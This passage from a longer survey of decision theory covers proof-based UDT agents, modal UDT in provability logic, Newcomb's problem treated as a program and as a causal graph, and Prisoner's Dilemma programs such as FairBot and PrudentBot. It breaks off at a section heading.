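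The proof does not assume that the conditionals about other actions are sensible, and sometimes they aren't. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, then it also proves that a leads to the first outcome on the list. The search stops there, and by step 3 the agent gets that outcome. So PA can rule out an action only when the agent gets the best outcome on the list. This happens in the example if the search tries High first. The first check succeeds, and PA can prove this, so it proves that the agent returns High. PA then also proves that Low leads to 3, but this does no harm because the agent has already returned High. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein claim that PA can never prove that the agent rejects a given option. The example shows that this claim is too strong, and their 2015 paper allows for the exception.

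Both papers derive the result from PA's consistency, but the result requires soundness when the agent has an oracle. We can see why by replacing PA with S, the earlier example of a consistent but unsound system, which consists of PA plus the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction". Since S contains PA, S proves that S is inconsistent, and therefore that S proves every statement. With the search in its original order (Low, Med, High), S proves that the first check succeeds and that the agent returns Low. S therefore proves that the agent does not return Med, and hence that Med leads to 3.

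When the agent runs, the first check fails because S proves that the agent returns Low and gets 1, so S would be inconsistent if it also proved that Low leads to 3. The second check succeeds, and the agent returns Med. It gets 2, although High would have given it 3. S can prove a false statement about the agent and still be consistent because it cannot verify the oracle's negative answer to the first check. For the 2010 agent, which uses no oracle, consistency is enough to rule out this error. PA can prove every step of an ordinary program's run, so a false proof about what the program returns would lead to a contradiction.

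The guarantee also depends on the agent evaluating itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the algorithm to find the best action available to a different program, one that always returns Low. PA easily proves that this program never returns Med, so it also proves that Med leads to 3. If the search tries Med before High, it names Med as the program's best action. Slepnev warned in 2010 that an agent reasoning about another agent in this way would fail badly. Soares and Fallenstein use the example to ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would qualify.

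### Why the agent cannot predict itself

Anyone who accepts that PA is sound can predict that the agent returns High, even when the search tries Low and Med first, but PA itself cannot prove this. The prediction depends on the first two checks failing, so PA would have to prove that it has no proof that Low leads to 3. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, this would prove PA's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

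PA therefore cannot rule out Low or Med, although the agent is certain to reject them, so the conditionals about them remain useful. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post asked why the agent could not follow the argument for its own correctness, conclude that it will not take the worse action, and then derive absurdities from that action. The reader later worked out that the argument assumes PA is consistent, which the agent cannot prove. In the 2010 version, the agent cannot find a proof of its decision because the proof that retraces the run is too long for its search. With an oracle, no PA proof of any length settles the decision, unless the agent gets the best outcome on the list.

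### Modal UDT

An agent that calls an oracle cannot run on a computer, but for many worlds we can calculate what it would do using *provability logic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a logic for studying what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability. Its formulas contain letters that stand for statements, connectives such as "and" and "not", and the box □ for "PA proves". The symbols ⊤ and ⊥ stand for a true and a false statement, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction.

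Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, starts with two actions and two outcomes. Let a mean "the agent takes action 1", so that ¬a (not-a) means it takes action 2. Let o mean "the better outcome occurs". The simplest agent takes action 1 if and only if PA proves that this leads to the better outcome:

a ↔ □(a → o)

This is an equation for a, because a appears on both sides. A solution is called a *fixed point*. What it is depends on how the world determines o:

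| When the better outcome occurs | o | Solution for a | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | ⊤ | ⊤ | takes action 1 |
| never | ⊥ | □⊥ | takes action 2 |
| after action 1 | a | ⊤ | takes action 1 |
| after action 2 | ¬a | □⊥ | takes action 2 |

In the last row the equation is a ↔ □(a → ¬a), which simplifies to a ↔ □¬a. Its solution is a ↔ □⊥. Substituting □⊥ for a turns the right-hand side into the statement that PA proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem is true only if PA is inconsistent. The two sides are therefore equivalent. PA is consistent, so a is false and the agent takes action 2. It gets the better outcome in every world where that outcome is possible.

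The agent in the table ignores proofs about action 2. The full search takes them into account:

a ↔ □(a → o) ∨ (□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o))

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to the better outcome, or if PA proves that action 1 leads to the worse outcome and does not prove that action 2 leads to the better one. Otherwise it takes action 2. If the better outcome follows action 2, the second part of the formula is false, since □(¬a → ¬a) is true. The equation again reduces to a ↔ □¬a, and the agent takes action 2.

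Larger problems use more letters and longer formulas, but *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a general recipe. The recipe starts with the agent as a program that queries the oracle about its own actions and the world's outcomes, and replaces each oracle call with a box. Every letter in the agent's formula is then inside a box, because the agent gets information about the world only through proofs. The world's formula may use the agent's action outside a box, because the world can run the agent. Substituting the world's formula into the agent's gives an equation for the agent's action.

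A theorem by Dick de Jongh, Giovanni Sambin and Claudio Bernardi guarantees that such equations have solutions. As Johan van Benthem states it, if a letter occurs only inside boxes, the equation has a solution that doesn't contain that letter. A mechanical procedure finds this solution, and any two solutions are logically equivalent. For a modal agent, the solution contains no letters, only boxes, ⊥ and connectives, and a computer can work out whether it is true.

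One way to do the calculation is in levels. At level 0, pretend that PA proves everything. At each later level, count a statement as provable if it was true at every earlier level. Here is the calculation for the agent that tries Low, then Med, then High:

| Level | PA proves Low leads to 3? | PA proves Med leads to 3? | PA proves High leads to 3? | Agent returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | Low |
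| 1 | no | yes | yes | Med |
| 2 | no | no | yes | High |
| 3 | no | no | yes | High |

At level 0 the agent returns Low and gets 1, so "Low leads to 3" is false there and counts as unprovable from level 1 on. "Med leads to 3" is still true at level 0, because its "if" part is false. It becomes false at level 1, where the agent returns Med and gets 2. An answer can change from yes to no but never back, so with a finite number of boxes the table must settle. The settled row shows what the agent with the real oracle does. The first two rows correspond to possibilities that PA cannot rule out. The agent would return Low if PA were inconsistent, and Med if PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency.

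Soares and a colleague implemented modal UDT in the programming language Haskell by extending a program that others had written for agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The output contradicted a result they had proved on a whiteboard, and when they checked the proof, they found that the error was in the proof.

Slepnev's modal version also plays chicken without a separate rule, as a commenter noted. Slepnev had written that the agent could never prove a spurious conditional. Benja Fallenstein replied with a counterexample like the one where the search tries High first, and Slepnev agreed to Fallenstein's weaker claim that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious conditionals.

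The calculation works only if a formula of provability logic can describe the world and the list of outcomes is finite. A commenter pointed out that if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the agent has to go back to a time-limited search.

### Policies and chance

In the first three forms, A() takes no input, so the agent has no observations to update on and is "updateless" only in a trivial sense. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes the term meaningful with a small change to the ordered search. The inner loop goes through policies instead of actions, and A() returns a policy π. The agent then looks up its observation in π and takes the action listed there. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that selects policies can in principle do whatever an updating agent would do, and can also follow policies that an updating agent cannot. The search becomes longer, since two actions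 and twenty possible observations give about a million policies. The modeller must also specify what counts as an observation, a question Soares and Fallenstein set aside.

Counterfactual mugging, the earlier problem in which an agent that would pay $100 on heads receives $10,000 on tails, shows how this works. As a program:

```
def U():
    policy = A()
    if policy("heads") == "pay":
        return 0.5 * 0 + 0.5 * 10100
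    else:
        return 0.5 * 100 + 0.5 * 100
```

PA can prove from the text of U() that the policy of paying on heads yields 5,050, the better of the two outcomes, so the agent returns that policy.

U() contains the probabilities as ordinary numbers and returns an average instead of tossing a coin, so proofs about it in PA don't have to handle uncertainty. Whoever writes U() must therefore know the probabilities and include them in the program. In a complicated world, the exact average may also be too hard to compute. One commenter on Slepnev's modal post suggested looking for proofs of lower bounds instead.

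Soares and Fallenstein think a general treatment of chance might have to replace proofs with probabilities conditional on A() = a. That would bring back EDT's zero-probability problem with deterministic agents. A commenter on the 2011 post proposed avoiding this by assuming a small probability p that a program choosing at random replaces the agent, which gives every action some chance of happening, and then taking the limit of the conditional probabilities as p approaches zero. Slepnev replied that the method works as intended only if the random replacements of different copies are correlated, which he considered unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

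### When there is no proof

Soares and Fallenstein intend the algorithm as a definition of the best choice, not a practical method, so they do not consider its use of an oracle a serious defect. They are more concerned about its need for provable outcomes. PA may be too weak to prove what follows from an action, especially if the world contains other agents searching for proofs about this one. If another agent has its own oracle, PA often cannot prove what that agent will do, because this might require proving that one of the agent's queries gets a negative answer, and any proof of that would also prove PA's consistency.

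The algorithms respond differently when proofs are missing. The 2010 agent returns the best action among those it has proofs about, the 2011 agent gives up if even one action has no provable utility, and the 2015 agent returns the first action on its list if it finds no proof at all. A reader of the 2011 post suggested assigning a utility of zero to actions without a provable utility. Slepnev agreed that this would work as an algorithm but was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal. He said that worlds of this kind often come from games between players in different positions, and he did not want to suggest that he had a good solution for those games.

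A default action can also make an agent treat its options unequally. Apart from its chicken rule, Nisan's agent cooperates if PA proves that cooperating is better and defects otherwise, so it can defect without a proof that defecting is better. Swapping the two actions in the world therefore need not swap them in the agent's behaviour. Nisan first proved what the agent does in one game but only conjectured what it does in the mirror-image game, and supplied the missing proof later.

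## Newcomb's problem as a program and as a graph

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the problem in print in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

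Nozick saw a good argument for each choice. Most people who one-box leave with $1,000,000 and most who two-box leave with $1,000, so one-boxing seems better. But the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and either way the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. EDT follows the first argument. If the predictor is right with probability R whatever the agent chooses, one-boxing has an evidential value of 1,000,000R and two-boxing has a value of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), so EDT recommends one-boxing whenever R is above 0.5005.

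### The proof searcher takes one box

As a program, with action 1 for one-boxing and action 2 for two-boxing, the problem takes three lines in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The line that sets box2 represents the predictor, who calls A() to find out what the agent will do. The last line calls A() again for the real choice. The predictor is never wrong because A() takes no input and returns the same action on every call.

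Slepnev's 2011 agent applies the chicken rule and then looks for a provable utility for each action. Two lemmas show what it does in Newcomb's problem.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

If A() returns 1, then box2 is 1,000,000, and the last line returns box2. If A() returns 2, then box2 is 0, and the last line returns 1,000 + 0. Both derivations use only the text of U(), so they hold whatever the code of A() is.

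**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other utility for either action.

Suppose PA also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would let PA prove A() ≠ 1, which the chicken rule prevents if PA is sound. The same argument works for action 2.

The agent therefore finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and nothing else. It returns 1, and U() returns 1,000,000.

PA proves Lemma 1 but cannot prove Lemma 2, because Lemma 2 implies that PA is consistent. The agent can choose well without Lemma 2, but we need it to rule out stray proofs that would lead the agent to choose badly.

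Descriptions of Newcomb's problem usually list four possible payoffs: 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. In this program, the highest and lowest could occur only if A() returned different actions on its two calls. PA can prove that it doesn't, so neither payoff affects the agent's choice.

### The causal agent takes both

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the same problem as a causal graph. The payoff depends on the choice and the prediction. These two are correlated, but neither causes the other. The prediction comes before the choice, and changing the prediction would not change the choice, because the agent can't see it. The graph therefore needs a common cause, which is the agent's predisposition to take one box or two:

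```
prediction  <-  predisposition  ->  choice
prediction  ->  payoff  <-  choice
```

An intervention on the choice removes the arrow from predisposition to choice. The prediction keeps whatever probability it had. If p is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, then:

- EU(one box) = 1,000,000p
- EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

The causal agent takes both boxes, whatever p is. In Death in Damascus, the man's expectations about his own choice could reverse his ranking of the cities. Here, the agent's expectations about its choice can change p, but taking both boxes is always worth 1,000 more than taking one. An agent that knows it follows CDT and trusts the predictor will set p close to zero. It will then take both boxes even though it expects to get little more than $1,000.

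MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure the quantities CDT uses. The experimenter finds agents similar to the one making the decision and randomly assigns each to take one box or two. The assignment has to come from outside the system, so that the predictor cannot foresee it. The opaque box will then be full equally often in both groups, and the two-boxers will average $1,000 more. To measure the quantities EDT uses, the experimenter only has to observe agents who choose for themselves. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the one-boxers will average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000.

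### One call or every call

We can reproduce both answers by replacing calls to A() in the program with a constant a. CDT's intervention changes the choice but not the prediction, so it corresponds to replacing only the call in the last line. The proof searcher supposes that A() returns a, which corresponds to replacing both calls.

| What a replaces | Payoff if a = 1 | Payoff if a = 2 | Better action |
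|---|---|---|---|
| the real choice, when the predictor's call returns 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 2 |
| the real choice, when the predictor's call returns 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 2 |
| both calls | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

A LessWrong post of March 2012, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, describes a causal agent that reads U() directly. The agent tries to evaluate each function in U(), and if one takes too long, it treats the result as an unknown quantity with some probability distribution. It can never finish evaluating a copy of itself, so it treats the predictor's answer as an unknown and two-boxes. The post's UDT agent has an extra module that searches for proofs that two functions return the same value.

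A reader asked how the causal agent would tell which of two identical calls was its own. A reply in the thread said that if both calls invoke the agent's own function, even a causal agent directly influences both, so it one-boxes. To get the usual disagreement between the two agents, the predictor must call a function with the same source code but a different name. Slepnev's three lines therefore do not settle what CDT recommends, which depends on whether the predictor's call counts as part of the agent's action or as a separate event.

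When the calls are explicit, UDT amounts to replacing every one of them. The differently written predictor from *Controlling Constant Programs* shows where the two methods part. Call its program A2():

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A2() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

A2() provably returns the same action as A(), but it could be a translation of A() into another programming language. Replacing every call of A() now changes only the last line and gives CDT's answer. The proof searcher still one-boxes because PA proves that A2() = A(). If A() returns 1, so does A2(), and box2 is 1,000,000. If A() returns 2, box2 is 0. Lemma 1 therefore still holds, although its proof now uses the code of A() and A2() as well as the text of U(). Lemma 2 follows as before.

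In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Nesov extended the example to three programs. The predictor runs the first, the second makes the real choice, and the third is the agent's code as the agent knows it. The world then contains no call to A() to replace. If PA can prove that all three return the same action, the agent decides as before. A causal modeller would have to recognise the second program as the agent before marking an action node.

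Nesov also considers a version in which U takes the real choice as a parameter, while the predictor still runs A2(). The problem is the same, but the parameter makes it easy to think that the agent affects the payoff only through that parameter. A marked node in a causal graph plays the same role. Nesov replaces the parameter with a call to A() and then ignores where the call was inserted. This works only if the agent can find the dependence by proof. If A2() always agreed with A() but PA could not prove it, the agent could not use that fact.

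### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. Lewis used the taunt as the title of a 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, and replied that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. On this view, the typical two-boxer faced an empty opaque box and took all the money available, while the typical one-boxer was lucky to face a full one and left $1,000 behind.

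*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) answers this defence by comparing Newcomb's predictor with one who pays only people who follow a particular theory, which is to always pick the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. These people get rich, but that doesn't show the theory is sound, because it gives bad advice almost everywhere else. A causalist can say that Newcomb's problem is rigged in the same way. The paper replies that the alphabet predictor pays people for how they reach a decision, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they decide.

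If A() is replaced with a single line that returns 1 without any reasoning, U() still returns 1,000,000, so the payoff doesn't depend on how the agent reaches its choice. However, this doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. A causalist who says the predictor rewards irrationality can mean that it rewards an irrational act, however the agent arrived at it. The two sides disagree about whether the act is irrational, so neither can use its own answer as evidence.

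Two-boxers reply that every one-boxer could have done better, if the prediction is held fixed and only the choice changes, as in the first two rows of the table. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the back of the opaque box but isn't allowed to speak. Whatever the friend sees, she will hope that you take both boxes. With Slepnev's U(), however, no program written in place of A() would collect $1,001,000. A causalist can grant this and still say that an agent in front of the boxes is choosing what to take, not which program to be.

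If both boxes are transparent, the agent knows everything the friend knows. In a version that MacDermott and colleagues discuss, the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it. EDT now two-boxes, as CDT does, because the agent's choice is no longer evidence about the contents. A UDT agent that chooses policies still one-boxes when it sees the million, because PA can prove that a policy of doing so yields 1,000,000 and that every other policy yields at most 1,000. UDT's one-boxing therefore does not come from treating its choice as evidence about what is in the box.

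Sjölander complains that people on both sides of this dispute declare a winner without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. He measures a theory by the average payoff in a population that follows it. Switching everyone from CDT to EDT costs each person the $1,000 from the transparent box. If the switch also raises the proportion of full opaque boxes by Δ, each person gains $1,000,000 × Δ on average, so the average payoff rises if Δ is greater than 0.001.

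If the predictor relied on age, sex and education, Δ would be 0, because a change of decision theory affects none of these. CDT's followers would then be richer. A predictor who reads eye movements or brain activity might detect the change. In Slepnev's program, Δ is 1. Sjölander's comparison extends to any theory that makes everyone one-box, including UDT, as long as the predictor's accuracy doesn't depend on which theory led to the choice.

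A causalist can accept all of this. Changing people's decision theory before the predictor examines them causally affects what goes into the boxes, so CDT recommends the change if Δ is large enough. This does not settle what someone should do once the boxes are in place.

### Predictors that classify and predictors that simulate

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the debate has lasted so long because people rarely ask how the predictor works. He thinks that CDT gives the right answer once they do, but that this answer is not always to take both boxes.

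A realistic predictor of human choices could sort people into categories and check what people in each category have usually done. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading habits and much else, and a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose each group makes up half the town, and 80 per cent of Norwegians and 20 per cent of Italians one-box. The predictor fills the opaque box for every Norwegian and leaves it empty for every Italian.

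| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegians | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Italians | $0 | $1,000 |
| Whole town | $800,000 | $201,000 |

One-boxers are richer across the town because most of them are Norwegian, but within each group, two-boxers are $1,000 richer. An Italian who decides to one-box is still Italian, and her opaque box is still empty. Neal compares this to a smoking version of the earlier chewing-gum case, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that people who enjoy smoking should smoke in that case, because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

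The two theories conflict only if the participants don't know too much about themselves. An Italian woman who knew that the predictor based its predictions on nationality, and knew how Italians usually choose, could work out that her box was empty before she decided. EDT would then recommend two-boxing as well. Neal spends much of the paper showing that participants could plausibly be ignorant enough for the theories to conflict.

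He also describes an impersonal version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what the majority does. Participants know that 80 per cent of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. Suppose a participant considers herself typical and initially thinks the majority is equally likely to one-box or two-box. If she decides to one-box, she should become 80 per cent confident that the majority one-boxes, since (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. Yet if anyone's opaque box is full, everyone's is, so two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

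A proof-based agent would also two-box against a predictor who uses categories. In the program, the predictor's line would look up past frequencies instead of calling A(). The agent could prove in PA from the records that box2 is, say, 1,000,000, and therefore that action 1 leads to 1,000,000 and action 2 to 1,001,000. UDT one-boxes only when it can prove that the prediction depends on what A() returns.

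Neal believes that near-perfect prediction of people would require simulating their thoughts in detail. He assumes that the simulation would be conscious, so a participant could not tell whether she was real or simulated. One-boxing costs her $1,000 if she is real, but puts $1,000,000 in the real participant's box if she is simulated. With even odds, the expected value of one-boxing under CDT is 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500 dollars higher than that of two-boxing, so CDT recommends one-boxing.

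In the terms used earlier, Neal's participant does not know which call of A() she is. She replaces one call at a time and averages over the two possibilities, whereas the proof searcher replaces both together. Neal notes that the real and simulated participants' gains add up to 999,000, which is also the difference between the proof searcher's two payoffs. The methods can still give different answers. If the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, Neal calculates that a participant does best by one-boxing with a probability of about 0.9998, which gains an expected eight cents over always one-boxing. This gain depends on the copies being able to choose differently, which calls of a deterministic A() cannot do.

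Neal's case for one-boxing also requires the simulated participant to care about the real one's money. He finds it bizarre to suppose otherwise, but accepts that a participant who cared only about her own payoff would two-box under CDT. The proof searcher doesn't need this assumption, because its utility is the value U() returns, which is the real payoff.

His analysis is about human beings. He points out that a predictor could easily copy an artificial participant running on an ordinary computer and predict it perfectly, but he leaves open whether the right choice for it would be the same. A predictor might instead work out what A() returns by reasoning about its source code, without running it. There would then be no simulated agent, so a causal agent that knew this would be certain that it was making the real choice and would take both boxes. The proof-based agent would still take one,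 provided PA could prove that the predictor's answer matches the agent's.

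## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, a near copy and a different program

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The opponent's payoffs follow the same pattern. Defecting gives a player 1 more whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Lewis argued in 1979 that this is a form of Newcomb's problem. An opponent that is certain to make the same choice as the agent takes the predictor's place, and its cooperation corresponds to a full box.

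### An exact copy

Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. On a causal graph, neither action causes the other, so an intervention on the agent's action leaves the copy's action alone. If p is the agent's probability that the copy cooperates, then:

- EU(C) = 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- EU(D) = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

The causal agent defects whatever p is. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

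For the proof-based agent, the game is a program that calls A() twice:

```
def U():
    mine = A()
    theirs = A()
    return payoff(mine, theirs)
```

The ordered search goes through the outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0, trying C and then D for each:

| Outcome | Action | Does PA prove that the action leads to the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | no: if A() returns C, both cooperate and U() returns 2 |
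| 3 | D | no: if A() returns D, both defect and U() returns 1 |
| 2 | C | yes, so the agent returns C |

The two "no" entries also depend on PA not ruling out either action. As shown earlier, PA can rule out an action only when the agent gets the best outcome on its list. Here that outcome is 3, which an agent can't get against its copy because one would have to defect while the other cooperated.

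The agent and its copy therefore get 2 each. Causalists can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that each would have got 1 more by defecting if the other's choice had stayed the same.

### A copy that matches 80 per cent of the time

Soares and Fallenstein also describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is still slightly better against this opponent, because it is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, while defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

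Let m be the probability that the opponent makes the same move as the agent. Cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better only when m is above 0.75. The threshold is this high because cooperating instead of defecting gains 1 if the moves match and loses 3 if they don't. In another of their examples, an agent plays against its own programmers, who can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

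None of this affects the causal agent, which still compares 2p with 2p + 1. The proof searcher can use the numbers only if U() calculates the average:

```
def U():
    a = A()
    return 0.8 * payoff(a, a) + 0.2 * payoff(a, opposite(a))
```

PA proves from this text that C leads to 1.6 and D to 1.4. With those values on its list of outcomes, the search returns C.

Suppose U() instead took a random value as input and returned the payoff of a single game. PA could then prove that cooperating gives either 2 or 0 and that defecting gives either 1 or 3, but not which payoff either action gives. The search would end without a proof, and the agent would return the first action on its list, C. With an 80 per cent match, this happens to be the better action. With a 60 per cent match, the agent would still return C, although cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8.

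The average can also describe a mixed population. Suppose 99 per cent of players run A(), the other 1 per cent follow CDT, and they meet at random without knowing whom they face. A player running A() gets 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.98 on average by cooperating. If A() returned D, every opponent would defect and the player would get 1, so the UDT players cooperate. A CDT player in this population gets 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98 on average, more than any UDT player gets. This advantage depends on CDT players being rare. In a population of only CDT players, everyone gets 1.

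### Two approximations of one theory

If the opponent's code is a translation of A() into another language and PA can prove that the two programs return the same action, the agent cooperates, just as it one-boxed against a rewritten predictor. The problem is harder when the two programs are similar but not provably equivalent.

In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, SMK (2022) argues that real agents would be in this position. No physical agent can carry out ideal UDT, so each would approximate it in its own way, for example by estimating expected utilities from random samples. In a graph with nodes for computations, the two approximations have separate nodes. Setting one's output does not change the other's, so an agent that intervenes on its own node defects for the same reason as an ordinary causal agent. An agent that instead conditions on its own output can treat it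 as evidence about the other's. With the payoffs above, it cooperates if it expects the two outputs to match more than 75 per cent of the time.

According to SMK, there are so many ways to approximate a theory that the probability of both agents using exactly the same one is too small to help. A commenter objected that SMK takes the nodes too literally. On this view, nodes are modelling choices that an agent makes because they are useful, so the agent could choose a coarser model in which both approximations share a node.

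A proof-based agent has no causal graph whose nodes need redrawing, but it must prove what each action leads to. If the other program closely resembles the agent but isn't provably equivalent to it, the resemblance affects the agent's choice only if someone has written the probability of a match into U().

### Programs that read each other's code

Now suppose the opponent is an unrelated program. In Slepnev's *loebian cooperation version 2*, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns C or D. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes Moshe Tennenholtz's solution concept for this setting, *program equilibrium*, which is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

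A very simple program achieves mutual cooperation in equilibrium. It cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But adding a single comment to one copy makes both programs defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and look for a less fragile alternative.

A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this, neither finishes, because each simulation starts another. Caspar Oesterheld, the guest on episode 49 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), has developed programs that avoid this regress by occasionally cooperating without running a simulation.

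Barasz and colleagues instead define FairBot, a program that cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. They call a program *unexploitable* if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does.

Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, which seems to allow mutual defection as well. To see why they cooperate, take two separately written FairBots, F1 and F2. Let P mean "F1 cooperates with F2" and Q mean "F2 cooperates with F1".

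1. From the code of F2, PA proves □P → Q. From the code of F1, it proves □Q → P.
2. A proof of "P and Q" yields a proof of each part. PA can verify this, so with step 1 it proves □(P and Q) → (P and Q).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "P and Q".
4. Each program therefore finds that PA proves the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because each cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. If two programs instead defect when PA proves that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate, the same argument shows that both defect.

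The proof doesn't assume that F1 and F2 have the same text, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, if both can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument. The result extends to ordinary programs with a large enough limit on proof length, by a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. In Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice*, two programs with different proof systems and length limits each look for a proof that they return the same value. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that, without length limits, this condition is logically equivalent to FairBot's.

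*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two FairBots are in equilibrium. They cooperate with each other, so each player gets 2. A player could get 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which no program can do. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so equilibrium alone does not guarantee cooperation.

### PrudentBot and the limits of robust cooperation

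FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, since FairBot can't change CooperateBot's action, and they argue that people routinely "defect" in such situations. Their facetious example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, and nobody would spread the cold in return.

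Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

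The table compares the payoffs of these programs with those of a causal agent:

| Agent | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Causal agent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FairBot and PrudentBot are both *modal agents*, meaning that their actions depend only on what PA, or PA with added consistency axioms, proves about the opponent's actions towards them and towards simpler modal agents. To treat FairBot and CooperateBot differently, a modal agent needs a test of how the opponent acts towards some other agent, such as the test against DefectBot. Suppose an agent considers only how the opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. Since PA proves the same of CooperateBot, the agent can't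 distinguish the two and cooperates with both.

PrudentBot still fails to cooperate with some programs that would cooperate in return. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* described a variant that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. This variant is unexploitable and cooperates with copies of itself. But PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do, to show that the variant defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against the variant, and each program gets 1. A stronger system in PrudentBot's test would fix this case, and Barasz and colleagues note that strengthening the test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it exploitable.

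No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Restricting the programs to modal agents does not remove the problem, because for any two modal agents that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot good enough for the opponents one would expect to meet, but leave open whether any useful definition of optimality exists.

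### Why reading the code does not change the causal agent's choice

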